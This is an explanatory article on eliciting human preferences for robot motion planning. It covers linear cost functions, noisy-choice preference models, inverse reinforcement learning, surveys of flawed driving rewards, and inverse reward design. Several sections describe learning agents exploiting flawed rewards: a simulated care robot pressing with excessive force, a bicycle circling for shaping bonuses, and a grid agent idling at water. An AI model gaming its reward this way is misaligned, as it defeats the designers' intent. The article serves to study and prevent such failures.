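# Eliciting Human Preferences for Robot Motion Planning

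## How a robot plans a motion and where human preferences enter

Motion planning is the problem of moving a robot from one place or posture to another without hitting anything. An arm carrying a cup across a desk can usually take many routes, most of them collision-free, but the people nearby still care which one it takes. As *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) points out, some people may want the robot to keep well away from them, while others care more about being able to see it, and the engineer who programs the robot may not know which they prefer.

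Eliciting human preferences for motion planning means getting this information from people in a form that a planning program can use, which in practice is a formula that assigns every possible motion a score. The program then looks for the motion with the best score, so omissions and errors in the formula affect how the robot moves.

### Trajectories, constraints and costs

The configuration of a robot arm is the list of its joint values. An arm with seven joints has seven values, so planning programs treat it as one point in a seven-dimensional space, where obstacles become forbidden regions. A path is a series of configurations that leads from the start to the goal and avoids those regions. A trajectory, usually written ξ (xi), is a path with timing, so it also specifies how fast the arm moves at each moment.

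The planner is the program that searches for a trajectory. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) sorts classical planners into two families. Sampling-based planners try random configurations and join the collision-free ones into a tree or a roadmap. Optimization-based planners adjust a whole trajectory to improve its score.

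A hard constraint is a condition that the planner may never violate, such as "do not pass through the table". Anything that is a matter of degree goes into the cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, where lower is better. Where to draw the line between the two is partly the programmer's choice. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues define motion planning as minimising a weighted sum of costs that includes collisions, so the planner could in principle choose a trajectory with a collision if it lowered the other costs enough, even if collisions are heavily weighted. When nobody states any other preference, shorter paths are considered better, and "planning cost", a standard measure of planner performance, is the average length of the paths found.

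Most work on human preferences uses a linear cost:

C(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of the trajectory such as its length or its closeness to a laptop. Each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. The planner returns the trajectory with the lowest C among those that meet the hard constraints. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, usually write the cost as a reward, R(ξ) = −C(ξ), and maximize it, which favors the same trajectories.

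Researchers usually assume that the robot knows the features and has to learn only the weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) states this explicitly, saying that the robot has its features from the start and "must simply learn the human's weights". Dividing the problem this way makes some sense, because people can often list what matters to them but find it hard to write down exactly how they would trade one thing off against another. Abbeel and Ng observed this difficulty in the case of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

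### An arm, a coffee and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. Each of the three possible trajectories has two features, its length and its closeness to the laptop. The weight on length stays at 1, and the table shows the cost of each trajectory for three different weights on closeness, with the lowest cost for each weight in bold.

| Trajectory | Length | Closeness | Cost, laptop weight 0.3 | Cost, laptop weight 2 | Cost, laptop weight 10 |
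|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 1.0 | 0.8 | **1.24** | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| B, detour | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.53 | **1.7** | 2.5 |
| C, wide detour | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | **2.2** |

The laptop weight sets how much extra length the planner will accept to reduce risk. Path B is 0.5 longer than path A but lowers closeness by 0.7, so the planner chooses B over A once the weight exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Path C is another 0.7 longer and lowers closeness by only the last 0.1, so the planner chooses it over B only when the weight is above 7. With the same planner, desk and hard constraints, the arm therefore swings the coffee right past the laptop at a weight of 0.7 and takes a detour at 0.75. Someone who types in a weight by hand has no obvious way to tell which side of a threshold it falls on.

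Every weight between the thresholds, from just above 0.71 to just below 7, produces B, so seeing the arm take the detour shows only that the weight lies in that range. Doubling both weights also leaves the motion unchanged. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which opened this line of research, calls this ambiguity degeneracy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the most extreme case. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it "explains" any observation.

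How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a unique answer is often unnecessary, because any reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one is enough. On this desk, a weight of 1 and a weight of 6 are equally good. But suppose someone moves the laptop so that the direct route has a closeness of only 0.3, and a detour of length 1.6 avoids the laptop completely. The planner then chooses the detour only when the weight is above 2, so the arm with weight 1 goes straight and the arm with weight 6 goes around. A robot that will work in more than one setting therefore needs its weights estimated more precisely than its behaviour in the first setting would suggest.

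### Working back from an answer to the weights

Hardly anyone knows that their laptop weight is 2. Most people can say whether they would rather see the arm take A or B, though, and a program can work backwards from the answer if it has a model of how answers depend on weights. The standard one is the noisy choice model, which the literature also calls Boltzmann rationality:

P(person picks ξᵢ | w) = exp(−β C(ξᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−β C(ξⱼ))

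The denominator sums over all the options offered. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choices are random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the lowest-cost option. In between, the person makes more mistakes when the options' costs are closer together. Someone with a laptop weight of 2 and a β of 2 would pick B over A 86 percent of the time but B over C only 73 percent, because C's cost is closer to B's.

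For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate scores from pairwise comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The paper adds a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, and the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a more theoretical defence, deriving the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of a person whose choices are, on average, within some fixed margin of the best.

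Bayes' rule then turns an answer into new probabilities for the weights:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot assigned to w beforehand, and the left-hand side, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. Suppose the robot considers only the three laptop weights from the table and starts by giving them equal probability. The person says they prefer B to A, and then B to C.

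| Probability of each laptop weight | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After "B over A", with β = 2 | 16% | 39% | 45% |
| After "B over C" as well, with β = 2 | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| After both answers, with β = 10 | 5% | 91% | 4% |

The first answer makes the low weight less likely but does little to separate the other two. It favours 10 a little, because a person with that weight would almost never choose A. Only the second answer makes the high weight less likely. If β were infinite, each answer would rule out every weight inconsistent with it, so "B over A" would eliminate every laptop weight below 0.71. For linear rewards, Jeon and colleagues describe such a comparison as a plane that divides the space of possible weights in two, with one side discarded. Real systems do the same calculation over a continuous range of many weights at once, and they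 often have to approximate the result because computing it exactly is impractical.

The last row of the table shows how β affects the robot's confidence. Given the same answers, the robot is nearly sure with β = 10 and undecided with β = 2. The higher confidence is justified only if the person really is that reliable. If someone whose weight is in fact 0.3 picks B over A by mistake, the correct weight still has a probability of 16 percent with β = 2, but less than 3 percent with β = 10. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Based on simulations and a user study, they advise setting β too low when in doubt. Much of the earlier work fixed β at 1. They prefer to measure it by asking people a few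 questions about a reward that the experimenters have specified in advance, and they expect it to differ between types of feedback, since some are much harder to give than others.

### Learning from demonstrations

The oldest way to learn weights from people is to let them show the robot what to do. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person performs or guides, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which that trajectory is the best or nearly the best. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its modern form. The noisy choice model also covers demonstrations, with the options now being every trajectory the person could have performed. This makes a demonstration very informative. If someone guides the arm flawlessly along B, that single demonstration shows that B is better than both A and C, which places the laptop weight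 between 0.71 and 7.

It also makes the sum in the denominator enormous. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an efficient way to handle it for problems such as road maps, where the possible moves are limited. Their algorithm starts with a set of weights and computes how much of each feature the model predicts, such as miles of motorway or number of hard left turns. It compares these totals with those in the demonstrations, adjusts each weight to narrow the gap, and repeats until the totals match. They applied it to GPS records of about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features for types of road and turn. On trips not used for training, the predicted route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's route, against 72 percent for a model that always chose the fastest route. The weights can be converted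 into seconds of driving time. For instance, each extra road segment counted against a route as much as 1.4 more seconds of driving, on top of the time taken to drive it.

Taxi drivers are a nearly ideal source of demonstrations because they are highly skilled at driving and do it all day. Few people can move a robot arm that well, because they have to coordinate many joints over time, often through a controller with fewer degrees of freedom than the arm. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019), 15 people used a keyboard to steer a seven-joint arm towards a goal while keeping it low and clear of a block. Many of them struggled, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". The robots that learned from five such demonstrations often did not even reach for the goal. In several cases the algorithm had put too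 much weight on avoiding the block. This became a problem on the real robot, as it did with the moved laptop, when the scene changed. The block stood closer to the robot in the test than in training, and the learned penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

Participants preferred the results of a second system, which used one demonstration and 15 choices between trajectories. They did not find it significantly easier to use, and several complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Because this system also started from a demonstration, the study does not show that choices alone would have done as well.

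Practice would help people control a robot with a keyboard, but some behaviour is too difficult for anyone to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of a person's choices between short video clips, which only required the person to recognise a better flip. Even a competent demonstration can mislead, because people do not always want a robot to act as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. An algorithm that learned from their driving would therefore drive less timidly than they want.

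### Feedback that asks less of people

The alternatives to a full demonstration require less skill but mostly give less information. To choose between two trajectories, a person only has to watch and pick, but the answer carries at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, so how much the robot learns depends heavily on which pairs it shows. However, Ghosal and colleagues found that choices become more informative than demonstrations when people act very unreliably, even with the same β for both.

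People can draw rules on a map for a vehicle that drives around a factory. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), users marked one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid, then chose between paths, some of which broke a rule to save time. The weight on each rule is how much time a violation must save for the user to accept it, so it is the same kind of exchange rate as the laptop weight.

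A correction starts from a motion the robot already has. In Zhang and Dragan's experiment, people taught a seven-joint arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. They took hold of the arm at one point along its route and moved it to a better position. Setting one configuration is far easier than demonstrating a whole trajectory, but the robot has to guess what the person would have wanted for the rest of the motion, and the weights it learns depend on that guess.

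Jeon and colleagues showed that the noisy choice model can cover all of these and several more, including switching a robot off. For each kind of feedback, one must specify what else the person could have done and which trajectory each option stands for. Switching off, for example, stands for "what the robot did so far, then nothing", which the person evidently preferred to what the robot was about to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same scheme for six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings and descriptions. The scheme is weak when the set of options is implicit, because nobody observes it and a robot that assumes the wrong set will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible act.

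Unlike other kinds of input, words can name a feature. When a person guides the cup around the laptop, the robot can't tell whether they care about the laptop, the edge of the desk or something else on that side. Saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" makes clear that it is the laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses that sentence as its running example and describes a system in which a language model turns such remarks into changes to the robot's list of features. The system learns from the words only which features matter, and it still needs demonstrations to learn how much each one counts.

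## Why hand-written cost functions go wrong

Zhang and Dragan give two reasons why good cost functions are hard to write. First, the things that matter about a motion can conflict, so it is hard to find weights that produce the right behaviour in one setting, and harder to find weights that also work in others. Second, the designer may not know what the users prefer, and more skill at tuning the weights would not help with that.

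Most of the evidence about tuning comes from reinforcement learning, where people write rewards instead of costs. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) collected 19 papers on training a program to drive a car, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of the reward functions closely, and for nine of them had to ask the authors for details missing from the papers. They devised eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward or a cost.

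| Check | What counts as a failure | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The formula pays for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 pay for ways of driving; of the 8 that Knox and colleagues studied closely, none discusses a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | The drive that people agree is worse gets the higher score | 7 of 9 fail |
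| 3. Risk tolerance | The formula accepts more crashes than people do | 9 of 9 fail |
| 4. Loopholes | The program learns bad behaviour that the formula pays for | No blatant case, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | 10 of 10 fail |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the formula until the program drove well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
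| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 fail |

A failure on any of the first five checks means the reward is faulty, while the last three only give warnings. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later criticized driving rewards on similar grounds, including that they combine objectives poorly and ignore the driving context.

These papers are about learning programs. A classical planner searches directly for the best-scoring trajectory, so its designers have less need to add hints that speed up learning, and unsafe shaping is probably rarer there. But a missing term or a badly chosen weight would misdirect any program that optimised the formula. Specialists wrote all the formulas in the survey, so it doesn't show how well ordinary users would write them.

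### A feature is missing

If a property has no term in the cost, the planner treats all its values as equally good. An arm whose cost covers only path length and closeness to the laptop may tip the coffee cup on the way, because tipping it adds nothing to the cost. Knox and colleagues note that a car rewarded for progress but not penalized for discomfort may similarly accelerate and brake harshly. They compared the ten driving rewards with a list of what driving affects, such as travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear and the passengers' experience. Most rewards covered time, collisions and progress, but every one omitted at least one item on the list. Knox and colleagues drew up the list themselves and admit that judging what a term covers is subjective, so the finding that all ten were incomplete is weaker than it seems.

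The consequences can be serious when a robot touches people. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports on a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. The robot earned at least 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The same study looked at benchmark rewards for humanoid robots meant to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned behaviours earned more than 75 percent of the reward, and two of the study's authors judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted two motions by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, to check that the learning program was not the cause. Both earned comparable scores.

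Someone can add a term for tipping to the cost function, or tell the robot about the problem if it accepts spoken remarks, but only after seeing the cup tip.

### Criteria come in different units

Once the features are chosen, the weights have to convert between them, as the laptop weight does for length and closeness. Driving needs many more such conversions, and Knox and colleagues found that some are awkward even within a single feature. The penalties for breaking traffic law, for example, include fines, hours in court and time in prison. The researchers suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms add up without weights. Official figures exist for some of the hardest items, such as the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation uses to price small reductions in the risk of death and set at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. But no comparable figure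 exists for a passenger's fright when the car brakes later than they would have.

Without a common unit, designers guess and adjust. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. The experimenters supplied all eight features, so participants chose only the weights. Six participants had a score that measured how well their weights matched an expert's preferences. The five without it adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and the landers trained with their final weights landed on the pad in 20 percent of attempts. The standard error was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one person's lander succeeded nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did.

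Sometimes no weights produce the path the designer wants. Suppose the detour B from the coffee example passes nearer the laptop, with a closeness of 0.5 instead of 0.1. It is still a sensible compromise, since it is shorter than the wide detour C and safer than the direct route A. But B now costs less than A only if the laptop weight is above 1.67, and less than C only if the weight is below 1.4. No weight satisfies both conditions, so as the weight increases, the planner switches from A to C without ever choosing B.

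*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that this happens to classical planners even in simple problems. For routes around two obstacles, where length trades off against clearance, the weighted sum found only a small part of the good compromises. The paper instead scores each trajectory by its largest weighted term alone. With a weight of 1 on length and 3 on closeness, A scores 2.4, B 1.5 and C 2.2, so the planner picks B, the lowest. With suitable weights, this formula can produce every trajectory that nobody could improve in one respect without making it worse in another.

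The drawback of the weighted maximum is that it is slow to optimize. For planners that search a graph of possible moves, finding the best path under it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) present an approximate method that runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier ones with similar results. They still describe the weighted sum as the most common approach.

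### How many crashes a formula accepts

The preference-order check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Hardly anyone would prefer the crash. Knox and colleagues could score both cases under nine of the ten formulas, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, is a clear example. It gives 1 point for every metre of progress and 0.05 for every kilometre per hour of speed gained. It deducts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane, and 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks it. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 kilometres per hour and then crashes halfway in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.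 A completed trip scores 1,003 points, so a program that learns from this reward has some reason to avoid crashing. But a crash mostly loses the points for the remaining distance, which shrink to almost nothing near the destination.

The other two formulas ranked the parked car above the crash, and the risk-tolerance check measures by how much. It adds a third drive, a successful trip, and finds the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

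G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the total score of a drive. Under the formula, driving scores higher than not driving if the car's success rate is above p, and the two score the same at p. The designer has therefore accepted the crash rate that p implies, perhaps without knowing it.

One of the two formulas, for crossing road junctions, deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A car that crosses in four seconds scores 0.8, one that crashes halfway scores −10.1, and one that sits still until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Driving and waiting have the same average score when the probability of crossing safely is p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 0.83. Driving therefore scores better once the car gets across more than about five times for each crash. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, this break-even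 rate is about one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

The other formula, for driving through crowds, breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. It is the most cautious of the nine, but by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is still 2,000 times the collision rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. By the same arithmetic, the junction formula would need a collision penalty of around 180,000 instead of 10 to break even at the drunk teenager's rate, and few people would arrive at that number by intuition.

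The accepted risk also depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. At junctions with a blocked view, the limit was 60 seconds, and a car that waits that long scores −3. If the other scores stay the same, the break-even point falls to about one collision every 50 metres, so the formula allows the most collisions where the driver's view is worst.

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. A program that is still learning crashes often, so under a realistic penalty its best option may be not to drive at all, and it would then stop improving. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward is meant to define the task and should not depend on how well the program currently drives. They suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training. Another reason for a low penalty is that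 one of the nine formulas comes from a racing game, where road-safety standards do not apply.

### Weights that work in one room fail in the next

A designer who tunes the cost function's laptop weight on one desk can't tell whether it will still work when the laptop moves. Yet most tuning is done this way. The designer writes a formula, watches what the robot does, changes the formula and tries again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that some people call this process "graduate student descent".

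For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 of them (92 percent) had used trial and error on their latest one. They then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty.

The world is a grid, four squares by four in most sessions, with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. The agent, the program that moves around the grid, has 200 steps and should be fed for as many of them as possible. It is fed only if it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water removes its thirst, which has a 10 percent chance of returning on each step. The agent should therefore drink, walk to the food, eat until it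 becomes thirsty, and return to the water.

Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the points per step under the task's own measure and under the rewards chosen by participants P23 and P25.

| State of the agent | The task itself | P23 | P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
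| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To test a reward, Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under it and checked whether an agent behaving that way ate as much as one optimising the task's own measure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 percent, had failed to encode the task, although participants had been told in the instructions that the food and water would move.

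P23's reward was one of those that worked only in the easy layout. On the small grid, the food is three to nine steps from the water. The chance of walking three steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9³, or 73 percent, but for nine steps it is 39 percent. In the far layout, most trips therefore fail, while an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.5 points on every step. The best behaviour under this reward is therefore to stay there and remain hungry. P23 said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but still submitted a formula that contained one.

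Rewards can also fit one algorithm too closely. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and changed only the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). During training with one reward, the agent was fed for about 47 of its 200 steps at 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99.

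Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 68 percent had overfitted their reward in this way. This is a weaker result than the 53 percent, because a reward counted as overfitted if another that the participant had dropped did better with any of three standard algorithms, and the margin needed was only four fed steps per episode (20,000 over 5,000 episodes). Some margins were much larger. With one of the algorithms, a reward that participant P20 abandoned led to about 28 fed steps per episode, while the one P20 submitted led to fewer than one.

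Overfitting to a discount factor is mostly a problem for learning programs, since many planners don't use one. Failure in a new layout is a risk for any robot used outside the room where it was tuned. Booth and colleagues tested only this grid task and gave designers an hour, which is less time than most would have, so it is unclear how common such failures are elsewhere.

### Hints change what is best

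A learning program rewarded only for success gets little feedback, since it may try for hours before it succeeds once. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that seems to lead towards success, which is called reward shaping. But the program optimises the sum of the rewards, without distinguishing the added ones from the reward for success.

In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a line of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. If the bicycle goes back and forth for long enough, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a program that was learning to ride a bicycle.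 They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but forgot to penalise driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer that earns a bonus for touching the ball, since the bonuses can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which rises towards the goal. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns

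F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the hints along any trajectory add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because everything in between cancels. Every trajectory from the same start to the same goal therefore gets the same bonus, and their ranking stays as it was. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns 2 but a move back costs 4. Going back and forth now loses 2 points, exactly as it did without hints.

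Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, can make bad behaviour optimal in some environment. A designer who makes such a change has to know the environment well enough to rule that out. Safe hints do not always help, though. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit depends on the program's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards.

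The driving papers mostly ignored this work. Of the 13 with shaped rewards, some rewarded the car for overtaking, and others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel or changing lanes. These hints are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In the racing game, the reward favoured the middle of the track, which was partly why the cars missed the best line, according to the paper. None of the eight papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely separated the hints from the true reward, so readers can't easily tell whether bad driving came from poor learning or from the reward formula.

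Designers also add hints to reward functions unnecessarily. In the Hungry Thirsty task, every available algorithm could learn from the task's own measure, which gives 1 point for each step in which the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Even so, 97 percent of Booth and colleagues' participants shaped their rewards by adding such hints.

### Designers judge moments, and programs add them up

P25 explained the numbers in the table by ranking the four states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and got 1, being both was worst and got −1, and not being thirsty mattered more than not being hungry. This ranking of single moments is easy to follow, but the program maximises the total over 200 steps, and under P25's reward the best way to do that is to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 on nearly every step, up to 60 points in all. If it leaves for the food, it risks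 becoming thirsty on the way, and each hungry, thirsty step back to the water cancels the reward from more than three steps of drinking.

In Booth and colleagues' study, 83 percent of participants reasoned this way at some point, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. The researchers consider this habit the main reason some rewards failed to encode the task. Their evidence is what participants said aloud while working, which shows how common the habit is but not how many failures it caused. Knox and Stone had earlier found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained a program by giving it feedback.

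The mistake is easy to make with a robot arm. Suppose an arm earns 20 points for handing someone a cup, which ends the task. The designer then adds 1 point for every tenth of a second that the cup is within 10 centimetres of the person's hand. Hovering there for two seconds earns as much as the handover. If the time limit is 20 seconds, the arm can earn 200 points by holding the cup just out of reach.

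Classical planners add up costs along a trajectory. If a robot carrying a full cup is penalized for every moment it spends near a laptop, the planner can lower the total by speeding the robot up there, where the cup should move most gently. A designer who checks one configuration at a time will miss this, because the penalty at each point is reasonable.

### The designer does not know what the user wants

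Zhang and Dragan's other reason applies even to a designer who avoids all these mistakes, because there may be no single right formula. Driving must satisfy many people, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators, and Knox and colleagues expect the right balance between them to differ by region. They suggest that the ideal might be many reward functions instead of one.

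A user's preferences can affect a cost function's features as well as its weights. If a car's progress is measured in the obvious way, by the share of the route it has covered, a taxi service that always drops people halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, since both average 50 percent. Knox and colleagues prefer the second service. But how bad it is to be left halfway depends on the trip, and they give the example of two passengers going to the same drug store, one for urgent medication and the other for a snack. The formula treats both trips alike because neither the engineer who wrote it nor the car has any information about why each passenger is going.

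Designers can try to compromise between users. Suppose half the users of the coffee robot have a laptop weight of 0.3 and the other half have a weight of 10. In the original table, the direct route A is best for the first group and the wide detour C is best for the second. If the designer uses the average weight, 5.15, the arm takes detour B, which is neither group's first choice. Language models can now write the formula too, but they depend on the same information. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that even an extremely detailed description of the goal often led to no better a reward than no description at all.

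## Tools that help people write cost functions

The main reason to keep a written formula is that people can read it. If the coffee arm passes too close to the laptop, an engineer can find the laptop weight and raise it. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) makes the same case for reward code in general, which a person can inspect and debug. Both are much harder with a cost stored in a neural network.

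Designers also seem to get part of the reward right. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model revise rewards that experts had written for simulated robot hands. On every task they tried, the revised rewards did better than both the experts' originals and the rewards the model wrote from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. If so, designers need help with combining the variables.

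### The formula as evidence

A designer who sets the laptop weight in a cost function to 1 has usually tested it on only a few desks. On the original desk, a weight of 6 would have produced the same detour, so the designer had no reason to prefer 1. The planner still treats 1 as exact on every other desk.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and only for the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write formulas that produce good behaviour in those situations. In terms of costs:

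P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(−β C(ξ̃; w))

Here w̃ are the written weights and w are the intended ones. ξ̃ is the trajectory the robot takes in the designer's test environment when it follows the written weights, and C(ξ̃; w) is that trajectory's cost under the intended weights. This is the noisy choice model again, with formulas as the options and β as the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the intended weights. The method is called "inverse" because it infers the intended weights from the written ones.

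Suppose the coffee robot considers only two intended weights, 1 and 6, and gives them equal probability. The designer had three formulas to choose from, one for each route, and chose the one that leads to B. With β = 2, the posterior is 48 percent for a weight of 1 and 52 percent for a weight of 6, even though the designer wrote 1. If someone then moves the laptop as before, the direct route has a cost of 1.3 if the intended weight is 1 and 2.8 if it is 6, while the detour has a cost of 1.6 either way. A planner that uses the written weight of 1 takes the direct route, while one that minimises the worst-case cost takes the detour.

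The calculation takes a lot of computation because the robot has to compare the written reward formula with all the others the designer could have written, and plan a motion for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut. The robot plans in the test environment with the written reward, treats the result as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations. The more skilled the designer is assumed to be, the larger β is.

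With a linear reward, maximising the average reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. The researchers therefore optimised for the worst case among weights sampled from the posterior. This only works with a sensible zero point for the rewards, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option has the best worst case. The average features of the robot's behaviour in the test environment worked best of the three zero points they tried.

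"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's map contained no lava, but lava covered 5 percent of the squares on the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, and any weight on it would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements per square. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that optimised the written reward as given. All the robots did worse when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

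The researchers generated the rewards in these experiments themselves instead of having people design them, and they acknowledge that real designers may make more systematic errors than their model allows. In their example, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible intended rewards need not match the set of available formulas, so the robot can consider penalties that the designer never wrote. But the robot's measurements must still be able to express those penalties.

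### One formula for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same idea to make cost functions easier to write. Designers normally look for one cost function that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let designers write a separate cost function for each environment, then combined these functions by multiplying the probabilities that each function gave to the possible intended weights.

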